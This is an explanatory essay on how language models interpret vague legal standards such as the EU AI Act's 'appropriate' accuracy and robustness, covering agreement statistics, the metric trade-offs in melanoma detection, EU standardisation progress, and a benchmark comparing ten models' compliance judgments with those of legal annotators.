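# How language models interpret vague regulatory standards, and whose reading they apply

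## What a vague standard is and how a language model applies one

Laws often state a duty with a general word such as "appropriate", "sufficient" or "reasonable", without giving a number. Someone then has to judge in each case whether the facts meet the duty. Companies, public bodies and some judges now ask language models that question. These are the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, and they produce text by predicting what comes next.

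Suppose a company sells software for sorting job applications. The software ranks candidates correctly in 91 per cent of test cases, and in 86 per cent when the applications contain spelling mistakes. A compliance officer gives these results to a language model and asks, "Is this system's robustness appropriate?" Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness from systems of this kind, but it does not specify an acceptable loss of accuracy. To answer yes or no, the model has to apply a threshold from outside the statute, whether or not its answer mentions one. The model could instead explain what the answer depends on, though a form with a yes/no box leaves little room for that.

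### Rules, standards and open texture

A speed limit of 100 km/h is a rule because the legal result follows once the police have measured the speed. A law that tells motorists to drive safely is a standard, since the result also depends on the weather, the traffic and how much risk the person judging thinks acceptable. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that a legislature gives a rule its content before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules usually cost more to write, but Kaplow argues that standards tend to cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the adjudicator. A cheap answer from a language model seems to remove much of that cost, which partly explains its appeal, but it does so only if it resembles what the adjudicator would decide.

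Legislators often choose a vague standard on purpose, because they cannot list every situation in advance and some do not exist yet when they vote. A general word also lets legislators who disagree about the detail pass the law and leave the disagreement to the courts. Regulators then publish guidance, standards bodies write technical specifications, and courts decide disputes. These bodies differ in their interpretive authority, meaning their recognised power to settle what the term means. A court's ruling binds the parties to the case, but a technical specification usually binds nobody unless a law gives legal effect to following it.

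Even rules have unclear cases. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but Hart asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", a property that philosophers of law call open texture. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, discusses Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, a counterexample in which some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it. Fuller concluded that a rule's wording never determines a result by itself.

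Hart's view was more modest. He held that doubt about borderline cases still leaves most laws clear in most of their applications, according to course notes from Pomona College. That seems true of "vehicle" but less so of "appropriate". The latter has a small core of clear cases (software that breaks down at every misspelt name is not appropriately robust), but most real products lie outside it.

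Rulings can shrink the penumbra. Heydari and Leowald (2026) illustrate this in *Closing the Loop* with the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court has banned a moped from the park, holding that its motor and ability to reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians outweigh its recreational use. A later court must then ban a motorised scooter that presents the same danger. An ambulance raises a reason that no earlier court has weighed, so the later court is free to decide either way. Courts have the same freedom in nearly every case under a new statute.

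In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear limits. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall. "Appropriate robustness" is both ambiguous and vague. It could concern spelling mistakes, deliberate attacks or a change in who applies for jobs, and even after the reader picks one of these, it is unclear how much robustness is enough. A definition can therefore remove the ambiguity without removing the vagueness.

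### Where a model's reading comes from

When the user supplies no interpretation, the model applies a default reading, which usually nobody has written down. That reading builds up in layers, beginning with training, when the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This text includes statutes and rulings but also newsletters, checklists and forum posts. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, suspect that a model asked what a word means draws more on what people have written about its meaning, in dictionaries or online discussions, than on how people use it. For a legal term, the model would then probably draw more on commentary than on decisions.

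Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions. Purushothama and colleagues compared models before and after this step. They gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked whether the policy covered the loss, considering how ordinary speakers would understand one word in it. In 84 of the disputes, most human readers answered that the loss was covered. Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, gave that answer in 80 disputes before instruction training and in none after it. Llama-70B's count rose from 28 to 59, although its two versions came from different releases, so the training step may not explain the whole change. These are old models, and the ones that gave the same answer to all 138 disputes can hardly have been responding to the facts. Still, a stage of training with no legal purpose greatly changed how often models answered that the loss was covered, and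 in no predictable direction.

In preference training, people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they rank higher. Some developers also write down principles and have the model criticise its own drafts against them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that these principles contain words like "harmful" and "biased", which themselves need interpreting. They also argue that training rewards one confident reading over a hedged answer, and so settles questions that people ought to keep open.

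A company that builds a product on the model adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. An instruction to "act as a cautious auditor" would plausibly make the model apply a vague standard more strictly, while "help our customers get to market" would plausibly make it more lenient. A system prompt can also define the disputed term, but even a detailed rubric leaves borderline cases that the model has to decide.

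The user's wording also affects the verdict. Purushothama and colleagues worded the question about each insurance dispute in nine ways, for instance by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the policy covered the loss. All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because several wordings contain negations, which these models (GPT-4 was the strongest) handled badly, and a wrong answer to a double negative is weak evidence of how a model understands an insurance term. But when the four most disruptive wordings were excluded, the other five still produced the same verdict in only a third of cases.

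Retrieval grounding adds text from outside the model to the prompt. In a common version, software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. It converts the user's question in the same way and places the closest passages in the prompt, where the model can use and cite them. This works well when a model misremembers the wording of an article. It does not supply a threshold that the article lacks, so retrieving Article 15 only returns the word "appropriate" again. If the collection contains guidance with a figure in it, the model may apply that figure, and the answer then reflects the reading of whoever wrote the guidance and whoever chose the collection.

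The remaining factor is chance. At each step the model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software should always take the most likely word, so identical questions should get identical answers, but they do not always. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined models that grade other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from small rounding differences that depend on how the provider's servers batch their work.

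### Stability, agreement between models, and authority

Calling a model's legal answers "reliable" may mean that the model gives the same answer when asked the same question again, that different models agree, or that the answer matches the reading of a body with authority to decide. Evidence for one of these properties is weak evidence for the others.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models answer the same legal question consistently. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, and used a model to condense each case into five paragraphs, with changed names and the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three models from 2024 which party should win, 20 times per question, at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 picked each party at least once on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o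 on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent.

A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. One case, which falls in Hart's penumbra, depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than "necessary". Because of rounding errors, all three models found the test met in some runs and failed in others.

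The three models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 per cent of answers but with the court on only 46 to 54 per cent, about the rate expected from chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the five-paragraph summaries may have tilted some questions, or that similar training may have given the models similar leanings. Disagreeing with the majority was also not clearly an error, since the judges themselves had split. Still, agreement among the three models was a poor guide to legal correctness.

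Newer models are fairly consistent on other kinds of judgment. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 89.8 per cent of items in a test about persuasion. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5 per cent agreement over five runs at temperature 0 for every combination of model and prompt tested. Neither paper used split court decisions, so newer models may still be inconsistent on hard legal questions, and consistency may depend as much on how close the case is as on which model answers.

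A model can answer consistently and still be wrong, but consistency is a tempting substitute for correctness because it is easier to test and needs no lawyers. On 30 questions about contracts, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that the small model Qwen-3.5-4B was right every time on 17 and repeated the same wrong label on two more, which would count as successes under a pure consistency score. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for repeatability while clearly favouring answers because of the position in which they appeared. A model that reads "appropriate" leniently by default would pass a repeat test just as easily. Consistency when the question is reworded has to be tested separately, because according to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*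 (2026), a model can become more consistent across repeated calls and less consistent across paraphrases.

A new law may have no authoritative ruling to compare a model's reading with. Researchers then use a panel of lawyers instead, and have to measure how much the lawyers agree with each other.

### Measuring agreement

The share of cases on which two raters agree flatters them. Suppose two models each call 90 of 100 files adequate. If they handed out those verdicts at random, they would still agree on about 82 files, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

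$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of files on which the two models actually agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, 0.82 in this example. If the models agree on 85 files, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. The size of the correction depends on how the verdicts are spread across the categories. On one widely used test of model graders, Norman and colleagues found that 85 per cent agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, explains that when nearly all ratings fall in one category, $p_e$ is so close to $p_o$ that small differences change kappa greatly and can even make it negative.

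Compliance ratings often run along a scale, and then a disagreement between 1 and 5 should count for more than one between 1 and 2. Quadratically weighted kappa squares the distance. de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, give it as

$$\kappa_q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, p_{i+}\, p_{+j}}$$

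where $p_{ij}$ is the share of items that the first rater scores $i$ and the second scores $j$, and $p_{i+}$ and $p_{+j}$ are the shares of all items to which each rater gives those scores. The numerator is the average squared disagreement, and the denominator is what it would be if the raters kept their habits but scored independently.

Suppose three models rate the robustness of six systems from 1 (clearly inadequate) to 5 (clearly adequate):

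| System | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Model B always scores two points above Model A, so the squared difference is 4 for every system. The value expected by chance is 5.33, which gives a weighted kappa of $\kappa_q$ = 1 − 4/5.33 = 0.25. Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its place in the rater's own order, is 1 because both models put the systems in the same order. Model C follows A's order much less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.5, but it is no more lenient than A on average, and its weighted kappa with A is also 0.5. B therefore agrees with A more than C does by rank correlation, but less by weighted kappa.

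A second form of the formula, also in de Raadt and colleagues, shows where the leniency goes:

$$\kappa_q = \frac{2 s_{12}}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \frac{n}{n-1}(m_1 - m_2)^2}$$

The $m$ terms are the raters' mean scores, $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ their variances, $s_{12}$ their covariance and $n$ the number of items. A constant gap between the raters enlarges only the last term of the denominator, which rank correlation doesn't have. For A and B the result is 1.6/(1.6 + 4.8) = 0.25, and without the gap it would be 1.

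Kappa also depends on how disagreements are weighted. For A and B, it is −0.125 without weights, 0 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between ratings, and 0.25 if it grows with the square of that distance. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people's ratings of seven items gave a kappa of 0.53, 0.63 or 0.74, depending on the weighting. A kappa reported without its weights is therefore hard to interpret, and one based on only a handful of items is not very reliable whatever the weights.

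Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. It equals 1 − $D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. With squared distances, alpha for all three models is 0.06, barely above chance. For A and B alone it is −0.10, lower than their weighted kappa, because alpha calculates expected disagreement from all raters' pooled scores and so doesn't adjust for one rater consistently scoring more generously.

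The difference between the raters' mean scores shows which rater is more lenient, which none of these coefficients can show. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people and models grade academic writing, reports this difference alongside agreement and correlation. In the example, the difference is two points. If a score of 3 counts as "appropriate", Model A passes two of the six systems and Model B passes all six.

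## "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, for example in education, law enforcement or hiring, which includes software for sorting job applications. Others are products, or safety components of products, that must pass an outside check under EU product-safety law. An app that examines photographs of moles for melanoma would probably belong to this second group, as a medical device. Article 15 applies to both groups.

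The first paragraph of Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The second requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The third requires the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The fourth requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

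These duties require very different amounts of judgment. Anyone can check whether the instructions state a level of accuracy, so the third paragraph works almost as a rule. "Appropriate" is a vague standard, and "as resilient as possible" is vague in another way. Read literally, it demands maximum resilience regardless of tradeoffs, so someone has to decide what counts as possible.

In most cases the provider makes the first compliance assessment itself. Some systems, including many medical devices, also need approval from an independent body, and national authorities can later impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

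Even the word "accuracy" needs some interpretation. In machine learning it means the share of predictions that are correct. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out that the Commission uses it more broadly, to mean how capably a system performs its intended task. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that accuracy presupposes a clear standard of correctness. In their example, an AI agent allocating scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single decision is plainly correct. Correctness is easier to establish for a system that assesses moles, since a laboratory can examine the tissue. A system that assesses job applicants is closer to the housing case, because a figure of 91 per cent correct depends on somebody's earlier decision about which candidates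 were good.

### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that before a provider can call a system accurate enough, it has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and what score to accept. Each choice is technical but also involves a judgment about which harms matter. Their running example is melanoma detection, and they begin with a real app whose makers advertised 99.8 per cent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

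An invented example shows how the choices interact. A clinic tests an app on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have melanoma. The app gives each patient a risk score, and the provider chooses the cut-off above which a patient goes to a dermatologist. With a low cut-off (setting A), the app finds 48 of the 50 melanomas and raises 190 false alarms. With a higher cut-off (setting B), it finds 42 and raises 48. The last column of the table describes a useless program that clears every patient.

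| | Setting A | Setting B | Always "no melanoma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 50 | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| False alarms, among 950 healthy patients | 190 | 48 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80.8% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of melanomas found) | 96% | 84% | 0% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are melanoma) | 20.2% | 46.7% | – |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.0% | 89.5% | 50.0% |

B scores well above A on accuracy, and the useless program scores above both. Accuracy counts every error equally, and 95 per cent of the patients are healthy, so the results for healthy patients largely determine the score. A scores highest on sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall. B is slightly ahead on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients whom the app classifies correctly. AUROC, another popular metric, measures how well the app's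 risk scores separate sick from healthy patients across all possible cut-offs. A and B are the same app, so their AUROC is identical and can't help anyone choose between them.

Annex IV of the Act requires the provider to list its metrics and justify them, but neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe a metric for a given use.

A provider can report sensitivity and precision separately or combine them. The usual combination is the F-score:

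$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

Here TP is the number of melanomas found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. A higher β gives sensitivity more weight. With β = 1, B scores higher than A, by 0.60 to 0.33. People often describe β = 2 as making sensitivity twice as important as precision, yet B still scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.55. A scores higher only when β exceeds about 4.35. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have this difficulty in mind when they warn that β does not act linearly. A provider who knows how much more it values sensitivity still cannot easily translate that into a β, and an auditor would struggle to infer the value judgment from β. Separate figures are more transparent, although the provider then has to set a minimum for each.

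The third choice is whom to include in the test. Melanoma can look different in different populations, and photographs vary with the device. Suppose five of the 50 melanomas are on dark skin, and both cancers that setting A misses are among them. Sensitivity is 100 per cent for lighter skin and 60 per cent for darker skin, while the overall figure remains 96 per cent. Annex IV requires documentation of accuracy for specific groups, which would reveal the gap only if skin colour was used to define the groups. Balancing a test set by sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis all at once requires either a very large dataset or compromises that can hide poor performance on combined groups such as Black women.

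With only 50 melanomas, the sensitivity estimates are also very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 87 to 99 per cent under A and from about 71 to 92 per cent under B.

Suppose the provider decides that 90 per cent sensitivity is appropriate. A's measured value meets that threshold, but the lower end of its interval doesn't, and Article 15 does not settle which of them has to. The provider also needs to justify choosing 90 per cent. A comparison with people seems natural, but the benchmark could be the average dermatologist or the best one. The appropriate level also depends on what the app is used for. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should outperform dermatologists. A lower level might be enough if the app only supplements visits to a general practitioner. If it sorts the waiting list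 so that likely cancers come first, even a level below that of the existing procedure might be enough.

### What a model commits itself to when it chooses

Suppose the provider gives the two settings to a language model and asks which has the appropriate level of accuracy. Moving from B to A finds six more melanomas and causes 142 more false alarms. Let U be the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one missed melanoma. A then does less harm overall if

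$$2U + 190 < 8U + 48, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad U > \frac{142}{6} \approx 23.7$$

Someone who wants to minimise harm will choose A if they consider a missed melanoma at least 24 times as bad as a false alarm, and B otherwise.

A model might well pick A and explain that missing a cancer is worse than a needless appointment. That is true but doesn't support the answer, because somebody who thinks a missed melanoma is ten times as bad as a false alarm would agree and should still pick B. The choice depends on how much worse a missed melanoma is, a number that appears in neither Article 15 nor the test results. Facts about the clinic, such as how soon a doctor would otherwise catch the missed cancers and how many dermatologists are available, would help to estimate it. The estimate also requires weighing a patient's death against the strain on a health service, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues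 note that even assuming an exchange rate between the two exists is ethically controversial.

The model could ask the user for U, or say which setting follows from which value. It could also answer that both settings are appropriate, or neither, because the Act requires an appropriate level, not the best available one. But if it only names a setting, it has made a value judgment, and the user probably won't know what it was. Researchers have already had models score technical files against Article 15, and a real file involves many such choices.

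### Robust in what respect, and against what

People often expect a robust system's output to change only slightly when its input changes slightly. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone must still specify which changes and outputs matter, and how small the changes must be. The paper distinguishes "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the disturbances the system must withstand.

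The first part again involves choosing a metric. A filter that selects videos for children should keep its precision high, since excluding a harmless video does less damage than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may prefer high recall and accept false alerts.

The second part depends on the use, the data and the type of model. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used the same broad kind of neural network to detect disease in medical images. In the first, on kidney cancer, the researchers tested whether someone could trick the network by subtly altering the images, using six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the second, on tuberculosis, they tested whether the network still worked on a different population by training it on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and testing it on American ones. Both teams compared AUROC with and without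 these changes, but a system could easily pass one test and fail the other.

Making a model more robust can also make it less accurate. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack. A provider may then have to give up some accuracy for robustness, or the reverse, and Article 15 uses the same word, "appropriate", for both.

When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the European standards bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness, a technical report on neural networks. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system does, and it surveys assessment methods without specifying when to use each. Tamponi and colleagues propose building standards in layers. General standards would set shared terms and principles for all sectors. Below them, standards for particular fields would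 list the relevant disturbances, with their causes and remedies. In medical imaging, the disturbances might include a different scanner or radiation dose. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of current tests and benchmarks. Providers could propose additions to it without waiting years for a standard to be revised.

This would help most with choosing which disturbances to test, because specialists know how scanners differ and a shared list would stop providers from testing only what their systems handle well. It would help less with deciding how large a drop in performance is tolerable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific standards will give explicit guidance on such choices, because standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. A repository that depends on providers' suggestions would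 also need safeguards against providers proposing tests they expect to pass.

### Who is supposed to fill the gap

EU product law usually states the result a product must achieve and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, and the provider remains responsible for meeting the legal requirement itself.

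Article 96 of the Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. These guidelines are evidence of how the Commission reads the law, but they do not bind the courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over how the Act is interpreted, and it would normally rule only after a dispute has reached a national court. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or ruling yet clarified what level of accuracy is appropriate.

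European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards the Commission had requested in support of the Act, then an extended deadline that August. In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard. The Commission cited that standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. All the other requested standards were still in development a week later.

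EN 18286 deals with quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. A provider that follows it can presume that its management system meets the Act's requirements for one, but not that its app finds enough melanomas. The standards closest to Article 15 are less advanced:

| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
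| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In draft |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project started in August |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In draft, out for comment from May |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In draft, out for comment from May |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | In draft |

JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework". By July 2026 Part 2 was about transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. Accuracy is now Part 4, and the summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to contain a threshold for melanoma. Robustness is now Part 5, a project that DIN, the German standards institute, lists in *AI trustworthiness framework* as starting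 on 4 August 2026. The drafts on cybersecurity and risk management have already reached the enquiry stage, when standards bodies collect comments, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* and CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

The EU legislature postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products have moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Authorities therefore cannot yet enforce Article 15 against the job software or the melanoma app, and court rulings on "appropriate" will presumably take longer.

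### The dispute over who writes the standards

A committee that wrote a minimum sensitivity into a standard would be deciding how many missed cancers are acceptable. Critics object to leaving such decisions to private organisations where industry has a large role. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement in standard-setting could dilute the constraints on AI agents.

A related complaint about secrecy reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In May 2025 the complainant sent the Commission a lawyer's paper arguing that standard-setting must respect the rule of law, especially transparency and rights of participation. They also asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that the participants share the minutes among themselves, and cited data protection and copyright as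 reasons not to release them. The Ombudsman then asked how the Commission would review finished standards, whether it had the expertise to do so, and whether it might replace deficient ones with its own "common specifications". On 27 November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

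The standards bodies answer that their process is open. CEN and CENELEC (2025) wrote that all national members and stakeholders can take part in the enquiry. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, reports in CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. That is some evidence that industry does not write the standards alone. But to save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided that a draft with a positive enquiry result can skip the final vote, and they will then address comments only in the next version. A consumer group's objection to a threshold could therefore go unaddressed in the first version, which may already carry the presumption of conformity.

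Another possible reply is that the committees will not make these value choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to concentrate on procedure, such as how to select, measure and document metrics, and to leave the hard choices to providers and ultimately to the enforcement agencies. If so, there is less reason to worry about the committees' decisions and more reason to worry about providers setting their own standards. The provider, or whichever model it asks, would still choose between settings A and B until an authority or a court objected.

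## Ten models and six legal annotators judge EU AI Act files

There is no official reading of Article 15 to compare a model's verdict against, so researchers have turned to people with legal training. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six legally trained annotators and ten language models judge the same 120 files for compliance with the EU AI Act. Each file is an excerpt from the technical documentation that a provider would show to an auditor, in this case for a fictional high-risk system. A language model wrote the files, because providers rarely publish real documentation and paying experts to write it would have cost too much.

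### How a model wrote the files

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the files in three steps. First it invented systems for eight uses: road traffic safety, gas supply, assessing students, spotting cheating in exams, hiring, dismissing workers, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. Next it received one article of the Act and planned how a system might violate that article. Finally it wrote the documentation from the provider's point of view, following the plan without revealing it. The researchers used the articles on risk management (Article 9), data (Article 10), record-keeping (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). They steered a third of the files towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

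The planning step already required GPT-4.1 mini to interpret the law. The prompt asked for violations that were "subtle and not blatant". For each one, the model had to quote a phrase from the article, write a detailed standard that experts would use to apply the phrase, and describe how the system fell short of that standard. For a phrase like "appropriate level of robustness", the model had to make up the standard.

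The benchmark treats the annotators' scores as the correct answers, not these plans, which the annotators did not see. Two of the six annotators were qualified attorneys, three were law graduates and one was a law student. Two of the six specialised in AI regulation. Three annotators read each file and scored the probability that the system complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They were supposed to spend about 20 minutes on each file, and could consult websites and legal commentaries but not language models.

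The ten models received the system description, the article text, the file and nearly the same instructions, but could not look anything up. The closing line was an instruction to be "rigorous but fair". Marino and colleagues then compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

The annotators also rated how closely each file resembled credible documentation. Of their 360 ratings, 276 were a 4 or 5 and 34 were a 1 or 2. Earlier versions of the prompts had produced obvious, superficial violations, so the researchers revised the prompts with some of the annotators until the files improved. The ratings and revisions reasonably address the concern that the files are unrealistic, but hardly any real AI Act files are public, so the annotators were mostly judging whether the files looked like other compliance documents.

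### Where the annotators disagreed

Krippendorff's alpha for the annotators' scores was 0.651. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement and attribute it partly to the newness of the Act. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators. On average, one scored files 0.917 points lower than the rest of the panel, and the other scored them 0.600 points higher. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786.

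The strict annotator may simply demand more before calling a system compliant, and no court has said that this is wrong. The two annotators' scores are therefore not grounds for dropping them as poor raters, as they would be if the task were measuring the length of a table. The two were also about 1.5 points apart, further than any two of the ten models, though this comparison is rough because each annotator scored only some of the files. A firm's results may therefore change as much when it changes its lawyer as when it changes its model.

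The annotators disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15. Both use very vague terms. Article 10, for instance, requires training data to be "sufficiently representative". One credit-scoring file received scores of 1, 5 and 5, meaning one annotator thought compliance very improbable and two thought it very probable.

Annotators could also mark a file as difficult to assess, but they rarely did. Marino and colleagues suspect that the annotators struggled to tell which files were hard. The instructions may also have contributed by warning annotators not to choose 3 automatically when uncertain. Either way, a lawyer's confidence about a file is weak evidence of whether another lawyer would agree.

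### Ten models, from strict to lenient

The table orders the models by average bias, which is the model's score minus the median human score. The last two columns give the shares of files that each model scored above and below that median.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average bias | Above median | Below median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
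| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
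| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

All ten models ranked the files in roughly the same order as the annotators, with rank correlations between 0.757 and 0.856. They differ much more in leniency. GPT-4o has the second-highest rank correlation, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but it scored 42.5 per cent of the files above the median and only 5 per cent below. Claude Sonnet 4 has almost the same weighted kappa as GPT-4o but scored more files below the median than above it, so kappa alone doesn't show how the two models differ in leniency.

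A model's developer is a poor predictor of its leniency. OpenAI made both o3, which is stricter than the median annotator, and o3 mini, the most lenient of the ten models. The kappa between these two is 0.45, the lowest for any pair. The highest, 0.92, is between GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini, which come from competing companies. o3 mini agrees far more with GPT-4o (0.87) than with the annotators (0.624), so if a firm used one of these two models to check the other, their agreement would mostly reflect shared leniency.

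Legal training did not make models stricter either. Marino and colleagues also tested two older models that other researchers had trained further on legal text. The larger one, Saul-54B, ranked the files about as well as o3 mini but was even more lenient, with a bias of +0.792. The smaller one hardly agreed with the annotators.

To see whether wording could correct the leniency, the researchers told GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" instead of "rigorous but fair":

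| GPT-4o's instructions | Average bias | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rigorous but fair" | +0.458 | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.558 |
| No instruction on tone | +0.492 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.575 |
| "Harsh but fair" | +0.125 | 0.722 | 0.791 | 0.642 |
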